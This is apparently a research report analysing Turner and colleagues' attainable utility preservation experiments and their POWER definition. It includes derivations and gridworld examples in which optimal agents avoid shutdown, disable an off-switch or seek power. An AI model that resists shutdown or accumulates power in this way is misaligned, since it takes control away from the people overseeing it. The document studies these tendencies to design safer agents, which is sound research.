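Turner and colleagues inferred from this that the optimal values of different goals are correlated, meaning that states from which an agent can do well on one goal tend to be good for others too. Without this correlation, they argued, one would have to generate an enormous number of random goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". Since five were enough, the agent's ability to pursue random goals must be linked to its ability to pursue the goal the designers had in mind, even though that goal was not on the list.

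Turner and colleagues inferred this correlation but did not measure it, although in worlds this small they could have computed the values of many goals in every state and compared them. The off-switch level has only about 19 states. Options has considerably more, and the agent's performance there suffered most when the number of goals was small.

The evidence that five random goals can prevent a side effect comes from only two levels, the ones with the crate and the pacing person. Model-free AUP passed four of the five levels, but the standard agent passed two of those, Offset and Interference, without any penalty. AUP would therefore have passed them even with useless auxiliary goals, such as goals that give the same reward everywhere.

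A simpler explanation of why five goals are enough doesn't require any of them to resemble the designers' goal. Suppose that shoving the crate into the corner puts half the states of the room out of reach. For a patient agent, the value of a random goal depends mainly on the highest-scoring state it can reach and stay in, and there is an even chance that the shove removes this state. The chance that all five goals have their best state in the half that stays reachable is 1 in 32, so with five goals the shove will almost always incur a penalty. The size of the penalty depends on how good the best remaining states are, and averaging over more goals makes it vary less.

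On this account, the values of random goals do decrease together, because they depend on access to the same states. This correlation between random goals extends to the designers' goal only if the changes the designers care about also make many states reachable or unreachable, and Turner and colleagues chose levels where this is true. A crate stuck in the corner rules out every arrangement with the crate elsewhere, and the person's disappearance rules out every arrangement that includes the person. No level contained a side effect that matters greatly to people but leaves most states reachable, or a harmless one that makes many unreachable. The experiments therefore do not answer Krakovna's objection about air molecules.

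### Random goals or better design choices

AUP passed two more levels than relative reachability. Turner and colleagues attributed the difference to AUP's stepwise baseline and absolute value, not to its random goals, and expected relative reachability to pass all five levels with both changes. They inferred this from the failures of AUP's inaction and decrease-only variants, and did not test that combination.

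Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar comparison. They tested three deviation measures with each of the three baselines, in levels with a crate, a vase on a belt and a dish of sushi on its way to a customer. They chose the penalty's weight for each combination and averaged over 20 runs. With the stepwise baseline, the robot passed all three levels using either relative reachability or attainable utility. With a cruder measure, which only considers how hard it is to return to the baseline state, the robot pushed the crate into the corner under every baseline. Whichever way the robot pushes the crate, it ends up on the crate's other side and can't restore the original arrangement, so this measure gives both moves the maximum penalty.

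Their software couldn't handle the stepwise baseline in the off-switch level, so they used the inaction baseline there. With both relative reachability and attainable utility, agents left the switch alone when penalised for all changes and disabled it when penalised only for decreases. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post summarising the two papers, reports one disagreement between them. With the starting-state baseline, the agents in Krakovna's version of the off-switch level left the switch alone, whereas Turner's disabled it. The rest of the results agreed, although each group had written its own code.

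Relative reachability, which involves no randomness, does equally well with the same design choices, so these levels can't show that AUP measures anything beyond access to states. The advantage of the random goals is that they require less computation. Relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, so the number of values grows with the square of the number of states. AUP requires one table for each auxiliary goal, and five goals may be enough.

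In the experiments, random goals served as a hard test because they gave the agent no hint of what to avoid. Turner and colleagues did not recommend them for practical use, where they expected better results from a few goals related to the agent's work. For example, designers could train a robot to handle vases, then to clean and then to make widgets, and keep the Q-values from each stage as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious task. The robot would then incur penalties for breaking vases, making a mess or damaging the equipment, without anyone listing these side effects.

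### How the random goals became the main result

The result's prominence changed over time. Turner first announced the paper online in a post that shared first prize in a competition for alignment research. Slepnev's *Announcement* gives the competition's closing date as 31 December 2018. The post listed random goals first among its key results, ahead of a procedure for setting the permitted level of impact, a new derivation of Q-learning, and the ablation. The evidence was still thin. In the draft, the agent succeeded in the crate room in 14 of 20 runs, which Turner thought was low, and later runs did better.

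The abstract of the February 2019 version did not mention random goals, but in the abstract of the final version Turner and colleagues wrote that AUP "surprisingly" produces conservative and effective behaviour even when the auxiliary goals are random and therefore uninformative about the correct one. Turner had predicted something like this for advanced agents in September 2018, but from an informal argument about power. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) summarised the gridworld research in one sentence, describing AUP as a penalty on changes in the ability to achieve randomly generated goals.

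The claim about correlation became less prominent. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reprints the paper as its first chapter. It keeps the finding that five goals were enough but omits the sentence presenting this as support for correlated values.

Turner said on AXRP that in 2019 there was only an intuitive explanation for why random goals worked. An agent that dies can't achieve any of its possible goals, and one that becomes faster can probably achieve most of them more easily. On a formal level, Turner said, "I had no idea". Turner began working through small Markov decision processes to see what AUP would do in each, looking for the structural feature that linked so many different goals.

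## Power defined as average optimal value, 2019–2020

Turner's search for a formal explanation of why random goals worked led to a second paper. Turner said on AXRP that the small decision processes turned out to matter beyond AUP because they were also "striking at the heart of" instrumental convergence. If dying makes an agent worse at almost every goal, a few random goals are enough to detect that an action is deadly, and agents with very different goals have the same reason to stay alive.

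In September 2019, Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador publicly disputed instrumental convergence, arguing that AI never needed to evolve and so lacks the survival instinct behind the urge to dominate. In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set instincts aside and asked which actions are best for most goals, given only the rules of the agent's world. To connect the answer with power, they needed a definition of power, which they had by January 2020. Turner and colleagues published the final paper under a new title at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

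### From optimal value to POWER

The definition was meant to formalise the idea in Turner's 2018 post that power is the ability to achieve goals in general. Optimal value measures this ability for a single goal, so the first step is to average it over many goals.

Turner and colleagues considered worlds with a finite number of states, in which every action has one certain result. As in the AUP experiments, a random goal gives each state a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards are IID, meaning that each is an independent draw from the same distribution, 𝒟, which need not be uniform. Without the IID assumption, Turner and colleagues said, they could prove little of interest, because a tailored distribution can make almost any action useful for most goals. The average optimal value of a state *s* is

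$$V^*_{\text{avg}}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\right]$$

where the average runs over all the reward functions *R* that such draws can produce.

Average optimal value already ranks states, but it has two problems. First, it includes the reward of the agent's current state, which the agent cannot affect. Averaged over goals, this reward equals the mean of the distribution, 𝔼[𝒟], so Turner and colleagues subtracted that mean. Second, the total grows without limit as γ approaches 1. With uniform rewards, an agent that can never leave its state has an average optimal value of 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, although it is equally stuck in both cases.

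What remains after the subtraction is a stream of rewards that starts one step from now. If the stream paid a constant amount *c* on every step, it would be worth γ*c* + γ²*c* + … = γ*c*/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns this back into *c*, which gives the full definition:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(V^*_{\text{avg}}(s,\gamma)-\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{D}]\right)$$

For the agent that can never leave its state, this is (0.1/0.9) × (5 − 0.5) = 0.5 when γ is 0.9, and also 0.5 when γ is 0.99. In general, POWER is the reward per step that an optimal agent could expect from the next step onwards, averaged over goals, with earlier steps counting for more. Turner and colleagues subtracted the same number for every state and multiplied by the same factor, so the normalisation never changes which of two states ranks higher at a given γ.

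### How much an option is worth

Suppose that an agent stands in a hallway with doors to *n* rooms and has to stay in whichever room it enters. For any goal, its best plan is to enter the room with the highest reward. POWER is therefore the expected maximum of *n* random draws. With uniform rewards, the chance that all *n* draws are below a number *x* is *x* to the power *n*, so the expected maximum is

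$$\int_0^1\left(1-x^n\right)dx=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

An agent with only one room available has a POWER of 1/2. With two rooms its POWER is 2/3, and with three it is 3/4. The gains shrink quickly. The second room adds 1/6, the third adds 1/12, and the hundredth adds about 0.0001. No reward can exceed 1, and an agent with 99 rooms can already get close to that for almost any goal.

The three-state crate room shows how the measure treats a side effect. With the crate in the centre, the robot can put it in any of the three positions on the next step and leave it there, so POWER is 3/4. With the crate stuck in the corner, POWER is 1/2. From the side, the robot can get the crate into the corner only through the centre, and this delay lowers POWER to about 0.738 when γ is 0.9. Moving the crate from the centre to the side therefore lowers POWER by about 0.01, while pushing it into the corner lowers POWER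 by 0.25.

### Options now and options later

Delay can also reverse a ranking. Turner and colleagues compared a state that offers two rooms at once with a state that offers three rooms after a wait of one step. Two rooms at once give a POWER of 2/3 at every γ. In the other state, the agent first has to pass through a waiting room, whose reward averages 1/2, before it can enter the best of the three rooms, whose reward averages 3/4. Its average optimal value is

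$$V^*_{\text{avg}}=\frac12+\frac12\,\gamma+\frac34\cdot\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}$$

Subtracting 1/2 and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, which simplifies to 1/2 + γ/4. This equals 2/3, the POWER with two rooms now, when γ is 2/3. At γ = 0.5, an agent has more POWER with two rooms now (0.667) than with three rooms later (0.625), but at γ = 0.9 it has more with three rooms later (0.725).

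The same reasoning covers longer waits. If the agent has no choice for ℓ steps and then arrives in a state *s*ₗ, its POWER at the start is a weighted average of having no control and having the control that it will gain:

$$\text{POWER}(s_0,\gamma)=\left(1-\gamma^{\ell}\right)\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{D}]+\gamma^{\ell}\,\text{POWER}(s_\ell,\gamma)$$

Three rooms after a ten-step wait give an agent with a γ of 0.9 a POWER of only 0.587. They give more POWER than two immediate rooms only when γ is above about 0.96. For a very impatient agent, with γ below 1/3, even an unlimited number of rooms after a one-step wait gives less POWER than two rooms now.

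In one of the paper's examples, the agent starts in a state from which it can reach two states on the next step and three on the step after, but every path then leads to the same dead end. The starting state's POWER is (1 − γ)(2/3 + 3γ/4) + γ²/2. When γ is 0.1, this is about 0.673, slightly more than the 0.667 of a state with two permanent options. When γ is 0.9, it is only 0.54, because a patient agent gives most weight to the dead end.

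### The least, the most and the same

Turner and colleagues proved several results to check that POWER behaves as a measure of power should. They described each possible future by how often the agent visits each state, discounting later visits. If an agent passes through one state, then another, and stays in a third forever, the visits count as 1, γ and γ²/(1 − γ), or 1, 0.9 and 8.1 when γ is 0.9. A future's value for a given goal is the sum of each state's count multiplied by its reward. The optimal value is the largest such sum among the futures open to the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had to specify in advance which things in their model were resources, but Turner and colleagues needed only a list of futures for this calculation.

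POWER is at its minimum, 𝔼[𝒟], exactly when the agent has only one possible future. With uniform rewards, a permanently switched-off agent has a POWER of 1/2, because the "off" state's reward, averaged over random goals, is the same as any other state's. A passenger on a train that circles through a thousand stations without stopping also has a POWER of 1/2, despite seeing far more of the world, because the passenger has no control over what happens.

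For a given number of states, POWER is highest in a state from which the agent can reach every state in one step and then stay in whichever one it chooses. Whatever its goal, the agent can move straight to the best state and remain there, so POWER equals the expected maximum of as many draws as there are states. The crate room with the crate in the centre meets this condition, so its POWER of 3/4 is the highest possible in a world of three states.

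The symmetry result is that two states have equal POWER if relabelling the states can swap them without changing the pattern of possible moves. For example, if each of four rooms has a door to each of the other three, all four have the same POWER. Two states also have equal POWER if they lead to the same next states, so a vault full of gold and an empty cell with the same exits are equal unless the gold changes where the agent can go next. IID rewards are essential here because they ensure that no state is more desirable than another before the goal is known.

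### Why this counts as power

The definition drew philosophical support from what Faridun Sattarov calls the dispositional view in a 2019 book on power and technology. On this view, power is a capacity to bring about outcomes, whether or not anybody uses it. The paper gives the example of money, which helps with many goals even while it sits in the bank. Turner contrasted the dispositional view with causal accounts of power in a five-minute talk in June 2020, which appeared under the forum name TurnTrout. On causal accounts, power depends on whether an agent's actions are necessary or sufficient for a wide range of outcomes.

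In a 2002 machine learning study, David Foster and Peter Dayan examined how optimal values in one environment vary across a range of goals. Turner and colleagues noted that Foster, Dayan and several other researchers had remarked that these values seem to contain important information about the environment. Averaging over goals is one way to extract this information, because what is specific to a single goal tends to cancel out.

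Neither kind of support is specific to the average. The median optimal value would also describe a general ability, as would the share of goals for which the agent can earn at least 0.9 per step. But the average is easy to work with, since the results on delay and symmetry follow from it in a few lines.

Turner was already uneasy about another part of the definition, which was that optimal value assumes perfect play. In his talk, he gave the example of a person facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. Some bizarre sequence of twitches might incapacitate everyone watching, because human brains are not secure systems. A perfect player would start with those twitches whatever its goal was, so the person's average optimal value is probably still high, although nobody would call the person powerful. To fix this, Turner preferred to ask how well a particular learning algorithm, such as one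 of roughly human ability, could achieve many goals from that position. Ben Pace, who was in the audience, did not see how to tell which solutions such an algorithm could find. Turner suggested limiting its data or search time, but had no clean answer.

Rob Miles, another member of the audience, raised a puzzle about an AI locked in a box. If the AI already has a good plan for getting out, it seems to have the power it would gain outside even before it acts. Turner agreed that this was the big issue with using optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs doesn't expect to become more powerful by following its own plan, but it can be surprised, for example when somebody lets it out.

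The January 2020 paper contains a theorem with a similar consequence. In the limit as γ approaches 1, no move can take an agent to a state with more POWER, because the agent could already reach everything it can reach after the move. Seeking power in that limit therefore means giving up as little of it as possible. When γ is lower, a move can increase POWER. With a γ of 0.9, for example, the agent that has to wait for access to three rooms starts with a POWER of 0.725 and has 0.75 once the wait is over.

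### The comparison with empowerment

POWER resembles empowerment, the information-theoretic measure that Amodei and colleagues had considered as the basis for a penalty. In a deterministic environment, an agent's empowerment over *n* steps is the logarithm of the number of states it could occupy after *n* steps. In an appendix to the final version of their paper, Turner and colleagues described two kinds of situations that empowerment handles badly.

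One problem with empowerment is that it depends on the choice of *n*, the number of steps considered. Imagine a robot that starts in a hall and has to return there between visits to two side rooms. After an odd number of steps, it could be in either room, so it has one bit of empowerment. After an even number, it is back in the hall and has none. Empowerment keeps alternating between these values as *n* increases. POWER takes all future steps into account, weighted by γ. When γ is close to 1, the robot's POWER is about 7/12, halfway between the hall's average reward of 1/2 and the better room's average reward of 2/3.

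Empowerment also ignores whether an early choice restricts a later one. In two example buildings, an agent first enters one of two rooms and then ends up in one of two yards. In one building, each room has a door to only one yard. In the other, each room has doors to both. The agent could be in either of two places at every step, so both buildings give it one bit of empowerment at every horizon. But an agent rewarded for being in the left-hand room and the right-hand yard may be able to reach both only in the building with more doors. With uniform rewards and a γ of 0.5, POWER is about 0.62 in the building with fewer doors and 0.67 in the other.

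Turner and colleagues conceded that one could adjust empowerment to cover these cases, perhaps by measuring control over whole paths instead of single states. They still thought POWER was better suited to Markov decision processes because it is defined in terms of optimal value.

But POWER with IID rewards is still open to the objections that Amodei and colleagues had raised. Their button that cuts the electricity to a million houses gives an agent a choice between two states, and so does a button that turns off one lamp. If this is the agent's only choice, its POWER is 2/3 with either button, because the rewards for both pairs of states come from the same distribution. Their note-taking bystander is also still a problem, because each set of notes counts as a different state with its own random reward. The notes can therefore raise the agent's POWER even though hardly anything depends on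 them.

### Why most goals can favour less POWER

Defining POWER allowed Turner and colleagues to ask whether the actions that lead to more of it are optimal for most goals. To answer this, they needed the share of random goals for which a given action is optimal, which later versions of the paper call the action's optimality probability.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook contains a grid of 11 cells, one of which is a trap. In Turner and colleagues' version, the agent can stay in any cell indefinitely, but it can never leave the trap. A sufficiently patient agent will enter the trap only if its goal gives that cell the highest reward, which is true of 1 in 11 random goals. For the other ten-elevenths of goals, staying out is better. If the trap stands for shutdown, and the agent will end up there unless it acts, then for those same goals it is better to prevent shutdown,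 however complicated the precautions are. The fraction depends only on the number of cells, so adding cells raises it without changing anything about shutdown.

When Turner announced the paper online in December 2019, Turner claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI safety researcher, and Rohin Shah pointed out that this claim rested partly on a misreading of one of the paper's results. Turner quickly amended the post and published an explanation. Turner wrote that agents usually head for states with more POWER, but not always, because an agent won't necessarily go out of its way to reach a place where it would have more resources.

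Turner and colleagues included a counterexample in which moving to the state with more POWER is optimal for only a third of goals. The following world has the same figures as theirs. An agent at a crossroads can go to a garden or a hall. In the garden, it can stay forever or walk on to the hall. From the hall, it must go to one of two rooms and stay there. It can't return to the crossroads, or to the garden once it has left. As γ approaches 1, a state's POWER depends only on the places where the agent can end up. From the garden, the agent can end up in three places (the garden itself and the two rooms), so the garden's POWER is 3/4. From the hall, it can end up only in the two rooms, so the hall's POWER is 2/3.

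For a third of random goals, the garden has the highest reward of the three, and the agent should go there and stay. For the other two-thirds, one of the rooms has the highest reward, and the agent does best to go straight to the hall. It could reach that room through the garden, but it would lose a step that it could have spent in the room.

| First move | POWER on arrival | Share of goals for which it is optimal | Contribution to the POWER of the crossroads |
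|---|---|---|---|
| To the garden | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| To the hall | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Turner gave a more familiar version on AXRP. Suppose you can teleport to every place on Earth except one, and you could take one extra step to get an upgrade that adds the missing place. The upgrade increases your power, but for almost every destination you do better to teleport right away.

POWER and optimality probability differ because POWER measures how well an agent could do, on average, once it is in a state, even for goals that gave it no reason to go there. The garden is a good place to be for almost any goal but the best place to go for only a few. Turner and colleagues described this as roughly the difference between a mean and a median. POWER depends on the size of the optimal values, while optimality probability depends only on which action is best for each goal.

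The last column of the table shows a closer link between them. The POWER of the crossroads is 3/4, and one can divide it between the two moves by multiplying the share of goals for which each move is optimal by the average reward those goals obtain. This gives 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 for the garden and 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 for the hall, so the contributions are in the same ratio as the shares. With uniform rewards, the two ratios can differ by at most a factor of two, because the average reward obtained by the goals that favour a move always lies between 1/2 and 1. A move that contributes more than twice as much POWER as another is therefore optimal for more goals. Turner's amended explanation relied on these contributions, which measure what each move is worth from the agent's current position.

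The original claim would still have been false under a different measure of power. Turner later described a world in which an agent can enter a dead end or take a path that leads, two steps later, to a choice between two final states. Any reasonable measure would give the path more power, since the dead end offers no choices. But if the agent discounts the future heavily and high rewards are more common than low ones, the dead end is optimal for more than half of all goals. The dead end gives the same randomly drawn reward at every step, and that reward is often close to 1. The path's overall reward is a weighted average of several draws, which is less often close to 1 because the draws with the most weight would all have to be high.

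The surviving claim is about an agent that has to choose between two sets of eventual outcomes. Turner explained on AXRP that if the sets don't overlap, then roughly speaking most goals favour the larger one. The crossroads doesn't meet this condition, because the garden also leads to both of the hall's rooms.

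## What the penalty measures and what the definition inherited

Turner described a mathematical link between the AUP penalty and POWER in a footnote to *Attainable Utility Preservation*, an online post from February 2020. When the auxiliary goals are random, the AUP penalty is a sampled estimate of an average over all goals, which is at least as large as the change in the agent's power. In the main text, Turner made the stronger claim that the penalty depends primarily on how much an action changes the agent's power, and only secondarily on whether the action nudges many optimal values up or down. The inequality in the footnote doesn't establish this, because it sets no limit on how far the penalty can exceed the change in power.

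### From the penalty to POWER

*Conservative Agency* describes the penalty geometrically. Each state is a point whose coordinates are the agent's optimal values for the auxiliary goals. The penalty adds up the differences between the coordinates of the point the action leads to and those of the point the no-op leads to. POWER depends only on the average of a point's coordinates, so two points can be far apart yet have the same POWER.

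AUP takes the absolute value of the change for each goal before combining the changes, so gains and losses can't cancel out. If an action raises the agent's optimal value for one goal by 2 and lowers it by 2 for another, the average change is 0, but the average absolute change is 2. In general, the average absolute change is never smaller than the absolute value of the average change.

Turner proved this inequality for optimal values in the 2022 thesis and called the average absolute change the attainable utility distance. The proof also covers actions with uncertain results. It applies to the version of the penalty that Turner and colleagues used in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, which takes a plain average over goals and omits SCALE. The conversion to POWER, the effect of SCALE and the worked examples below are new calculations made for this report.

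Assume that every action has one certain result and that rewards are IID across states. Let *s*ₐ be the state that follows action *a*, and *s*∅ the state that follows the no-op. Both Q-values include the reward of the current state, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The average penalty per goal, before scaling, is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_R\bigl|Q^*_R(s,a)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)\bigr|=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_R\bigl|V^*_R(s_a)-V^*_R(s_\varnothing)\bigr|\;\ge\;\gamma\,\bigl|V^*_{\text{avg}}(s_a)-V^*_{\text{avg}}(s_\varnothing)\bigr|$$

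Rearranging the definition of POWER shows that the average optimal value of a state is 𝔼[𝒟] plus γ/(1 − γ) times its POWER. The 𝔼[𝒟] terms cancel, leaving

$$\text{average penalty per goal}\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\,\bigl|\text{POWER}(s_a,\gamma)-\text{POWER}(s_\varnothing,\gamma)\bigr|$$

The gridworld experiments use a γ of 0.996, so the factor multiplying the change in POWER is about 248. An action that changes POWER by 0.25 therefore incurs an average penalty of at least 62 per goal.

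The 2019 version of AUP then divides by SCALE. For a large number of goals, SCALE divided by the number of goals approaches

$$\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)\bigr]=(1+\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{D}]+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\,\text{POWER}(s_\varnothing,\gamma)$$

As γ approaches 1, the second term grows without limit and the first becomes negligible. The same large factor appears in the bound on the penalty, so it cancels, and the bound becomes the relative change in POWER:

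$$\frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\bigl|\text{POWER}(s_a)-\text{POWER}(s_\varnothing)\bigr|}{\text{POWER}(s_\varnothing)}$$

If the agent would have a POWER of 0.75 after waiting, SCALE is about 187 per goal when γ is 0.996. The minimum penalty of 62 is then 33% of SCALE, which almost exactly matches the one-third relative change in POWER. So if an action's penalty is 5% of SCALE, the action cannot have changed the agent's POWER by much more than 5%.

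### Three moves with a crate

A large penalty is harder to interpret, as three examples with uniform rewards and γ close to 1 show. When γ is this high, the few steps needed to reach a place hardly matter, so the normalised value of a goal is the highest reward among the places where the crate can end up.

In the first example, the shove in the three-state crate room lowers POWER from 3/4 to 1/2. No goal gains from the shove, because the robot could have waited and put the crate in the corner later. The penalty therefore equals the drop in POWER, 0.25.

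Now suppose a cart is about to leave the room for good, and the robot can push the crate onto it. The crate can then never come back, so POWER again falls from 3/4 to 1/2. But for one random goal in four, the cart is the best of the four places, so pushing the crate onto it gains reward that waiting would lose. The expected highest reward is 4/5 with all four places and 3/4 with the three in the room, so these gains average 1/20, or 0.05, over all goals. Since the net loss is 0.25, the losses must average 0.30. The penalty adds the gains and losses together, which gives 0.35.

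In the last example, a belt is carrying the crate towards a pit, and the robot can divert it into another pit. The crate can't leave either one. The agent has only one possible future in both cases, so its POWER is 1/2 whatever it does. But a random goal assigns the two pits different rewards, and two uniform draws differ by 1/3 on average.

| Action, compared with waiting | Average loss | Average gain | Penalty | Change in POWER | Penalty divided by SCALE |
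|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoving the crate into the corner | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 |
| Pushing it onto the departing cart | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 | −0.25 | 0.47 |
| Diverting it from one pit to the other | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

Before scaling, the penalties are in the same units as POWER. After scaling, diverting the crate has the highest penalty of the three, because SCALE is smallest when the agent would have had little ability anyway. An AUP agent with random goals would therefore be more reluctant to choose between two pits than to give up two of its three options.

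These examples suggest that the penalty and the change in POWER agree when the agent could still reach the action's result after waiting. No goal then gains from acting now, apart from the small effect of delay, so all the changes are losses, and the normalised penalty equals the fall in POWER in the limit as γ approaches 1. The two can differ only when waiting forfeits an opportunity, as with the cart and the diverted crate.

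The two gridworld levels in which five random goals prevented a side effect are both of the simpler kind. A robot that waits can still push the crate into the corner on the next step or bump into the pacing person a little later. In these levels, the penalty for the side effect closely approximates an estimate of lost POWER. This supports Turner's explanation of the result, but it doesn't distinguish that explanation from the simpler one based on access to states, because when the agent can stay wherever it ends up and γ is close to 1, measuring its POWER amounts to counting the states where it can stay.

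The rule also clarifies Turner's conjecture that power is a common currency for achieving goals. When an action only removes options, the agent's ability to pursue each goal either falls or stays the same, as the conjecture suggests. When an action exchanges one set of options for another, the agent becomes more able to achieve some goals and less able to achieve others. Measuring a sample of goals will detect the change, but the size of the penalty won't show whether the agent has more power or less.

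Ordinary movement also changes optimal values a little. Turner showed that the attainable utility distance is zero only if the action and the no-op lead to the same states with the same probabilities, so every other action has some penalty. But if the agent can get from either resulting state to the other in one step, the average difference in optimal value is less than 1, while optimal values can be as high as 250 when γ is 0.996. In the final version of the power paper, Turner and colleagues also showed that two states this closely connected can differ in POWER by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.004 here. Turner's claim that power is the main influence on the penalty therefore works well for reversible steps and for irreversible actions that the agent could postpone, but it is wrong for choices like the one between the two pits.

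### Five goals or thirty

All these figures are averages over every possible random goal, whereas the experiments used 30 goals by default and sometimes only five. Turner derived a limit on the resulting error. For *n* goals with rewards between 0 and 1, and with values normalised so that they lie in the same range, the probability that the estimated penalty is wrong by at least ε is no more than

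$$2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With five goals, this guarantees only that the error is below about 0.61 with 95% probability, which is of little use for a quantity between 0 and 1. With 30 goals, the limit is about 0.25, still as large as the whole penalty for shoving the crate into the corner.

The guarantee has to cover the worst case, but the typical error in the crate example is much smaller. The penalty for the shove has a standard deviation of about 0.27 across random goals, so the standard error of the average is 0.12 with five goals and 0.05 with 30. Five goals are too few to reliably distinguish the average penalty for the shove, 0.25, from that for the cart, 0.35.

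Avoiding the corner requires much less precision. The shove only has to receive a higher penalty than a reversible move to the side, whose normalised penalty is close to zero. A random goal adds nothing to the shove's penalty if the corner ranks highest under that goal, which happens one time in three. This happens for all five goals only one time in 243, so a very noisy estimate can still produce the right behaviour in a small level. However, the noise affects how the penalty compares with the task reward, so the same λ can make an agent cautious with one set of goals and less cautious with another. The agent keeps the same goals throughout a trial, so further training doesn't remove the error.

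Adding more goals doesn't bring the penalty closer to the change in POWER either. With enough goals, the estimate for diverting the crate settles at 1/3, although the change in POWER is zero. To estimate the change in POWER, one would have to average the gains and losses before taking the absolute value. The same tables of Q-values are enough for this calculation, but it needs more goals to be useful. For the diverted crate, it would still give about 0.15 on average with five goals and about 0.06 with 30. Turner proved that the same formula limits the sampling error for POWER itself.

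### What carried over

The formal definition of power used many of the same elements as the gridworld experiments. The comparison below uses AUP as Turner and colleagues tested it in 2019 and POWER as they first defined it in January 2020.

| Design choice | AUP with random goals | POWER | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which goals count | A uniform random reward for every state | An IID reward for every state, uniform in the main examples | Kept |
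| How ability is measured | Optimal value, estimated by learning | Exact optimal value | Kept |
| Whose ability it is | The agent's | The agent's | Kept |
| What the agent can observe | The state of the board | The state | Kept |
| How delay counts | Discounting, with γ usually 0.996 | Discounting, with any γ | Kept |
| Point of comparison | The no-op | None | Dropped |
| Gains and losses | Absolute value for each goal | They can cancel out | Dropped |
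| The task | A primary reward and a penalty weight, λ | None | Dropped |
| Number of goals | A sample, usually 30 | All goals in the distribution | Changed |
| Normalisation | Division by SCALE | Subtraction of the mean reward, then multiplication by (1 − γ)/γ | Changed |
| Shutdown | Worth 0 for every goal | A state with its own random reward, worth 1/2 on average | Changed |

AUP uses random goals only to calculate the penalty. In their research on power, Turner and colleagues used goals of the same form, but imagined agents that actually pursue them and asked which actions would be best for most of these agents. A meaningless goal can detect change well even if no real agent is likely to have it, so the success of random goals in the gridworlds is not evidence that a uniform distribution describes the goals AI systems will have.

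The focus on the agent also began as a practical choice because, as Turner said on AXRP, it is hard even to specify what actions are available to a human. A robot's abilities are an imperfect substitute, since it might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner. The work on POWER is about what the agent itself will seek, so the agent's ability is no longer a substitute for anyone else's. But the underlying worry is that an agent might take power from people, and POWER doesn't measure people's power. In the final version of the power paper, Turner and colleagues wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents seeking POWER tend to disempower others.

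POWER also kept the full observability of the gridworlds instead of returning to the histories of actions and observations that Turner used in 2018. Turner's reply to Krakovna's objection about air molecules relied on those histories, so it doesn't carry over to the definition. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that most real tasks are only partially observable and left this case to future work.

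### What the definition left out

POWER assigns a number to a single state, and Turner and colleagues then compare actions by which leads to more of it. This avoids having to choose a no-op. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of an agent that must always move forward through a branching tree. Every move closes off some branches, and none is a natural baseline for AUP, but each point in the tree still has a POWER value.

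Turner also considered using the definition to replace the missing no-op. In worlds where the main danger is breaking things, the baseline could be the behaviour that maximises POWER over uniform goals. In the crate room, that means keeping the crate out of the corner. Turner would not use such a baseline for an agent that could acquire great power in the real world. Daniel Filan, the host, suggested a baseline that merely maintains the agent's current power, which Turner thought was probably better. But both baseline behaviours would include taking the sushi off a conveyor belt before it fell off the end, even though the agent should leave it alone.

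Subtracting one Q-value from another cancels the current state's reward. Removing the no-op left a measure of a single state, in which that reward remains, so Turner and colleagues had to add a new normalisation that subtracts the mean reward.

The definition of POWER replaces SCALE with the factor (1 − γ)/γ, which also keeps values from growing without limit but responds differently to changes in reward. Doubling every reward doubles differences in POWER but doesn't change the scaled penalty. Adding 1 to every reward shrinks the scaled penalty but doesn't change differences in POWER. POWER is therefore better for measuring absolute differences, while SCALE makes a loss count for more when the agent has little ability to begin with.

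The definition of POWER did not inherit the penalty's absolute value, because it measures a single state. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner admitted that there had been no clear principled reason for using the absolute value in 2018, although the results seemed good. Turner later argued that the penalty should discourage gains in power as well as losses, because an agent that gains power often makes life harder for others. A difference in POWER shows the direction of the change, so designers can decide separately whether to penalise gains, losses or both.

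### What being switched off is worth

In the gridworlds, shutdown ends the episode, and the agent then earns no reward for any auxiliary goal. This convention goes back to the empty tape in Turner's 2018 proposal. Under POWER, "off" is an ordinary state with its own random reward, which the agent collects at every step it spends there.

Suppose that someone will switch off the robot in the crate room unless it disables the switch. If it does so, it can put the crate in any of the three positions but can never switch itself off. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the two conventions give very different results:

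| | "Off" is worth 0 | "Off" has a random reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per step when off | 0 | 0.50 |
| Average value per step when on | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Average gain from disabling the switch | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| AUP penalty for disabling it, before scaling | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Share of goals for which staying on is better | All | 3/4 |

The change of convention reduces the average gain from disabling the switch by two-thirds. It also makes the penalty larger than the average gain, because being off is now better for one goal in four. A switched-off robot has the same POWER as one whose crate is stuck in the corner, because each has only one possible future. But if "off" is worth 0, the robot loses three times as much from shutdown as from the shove.

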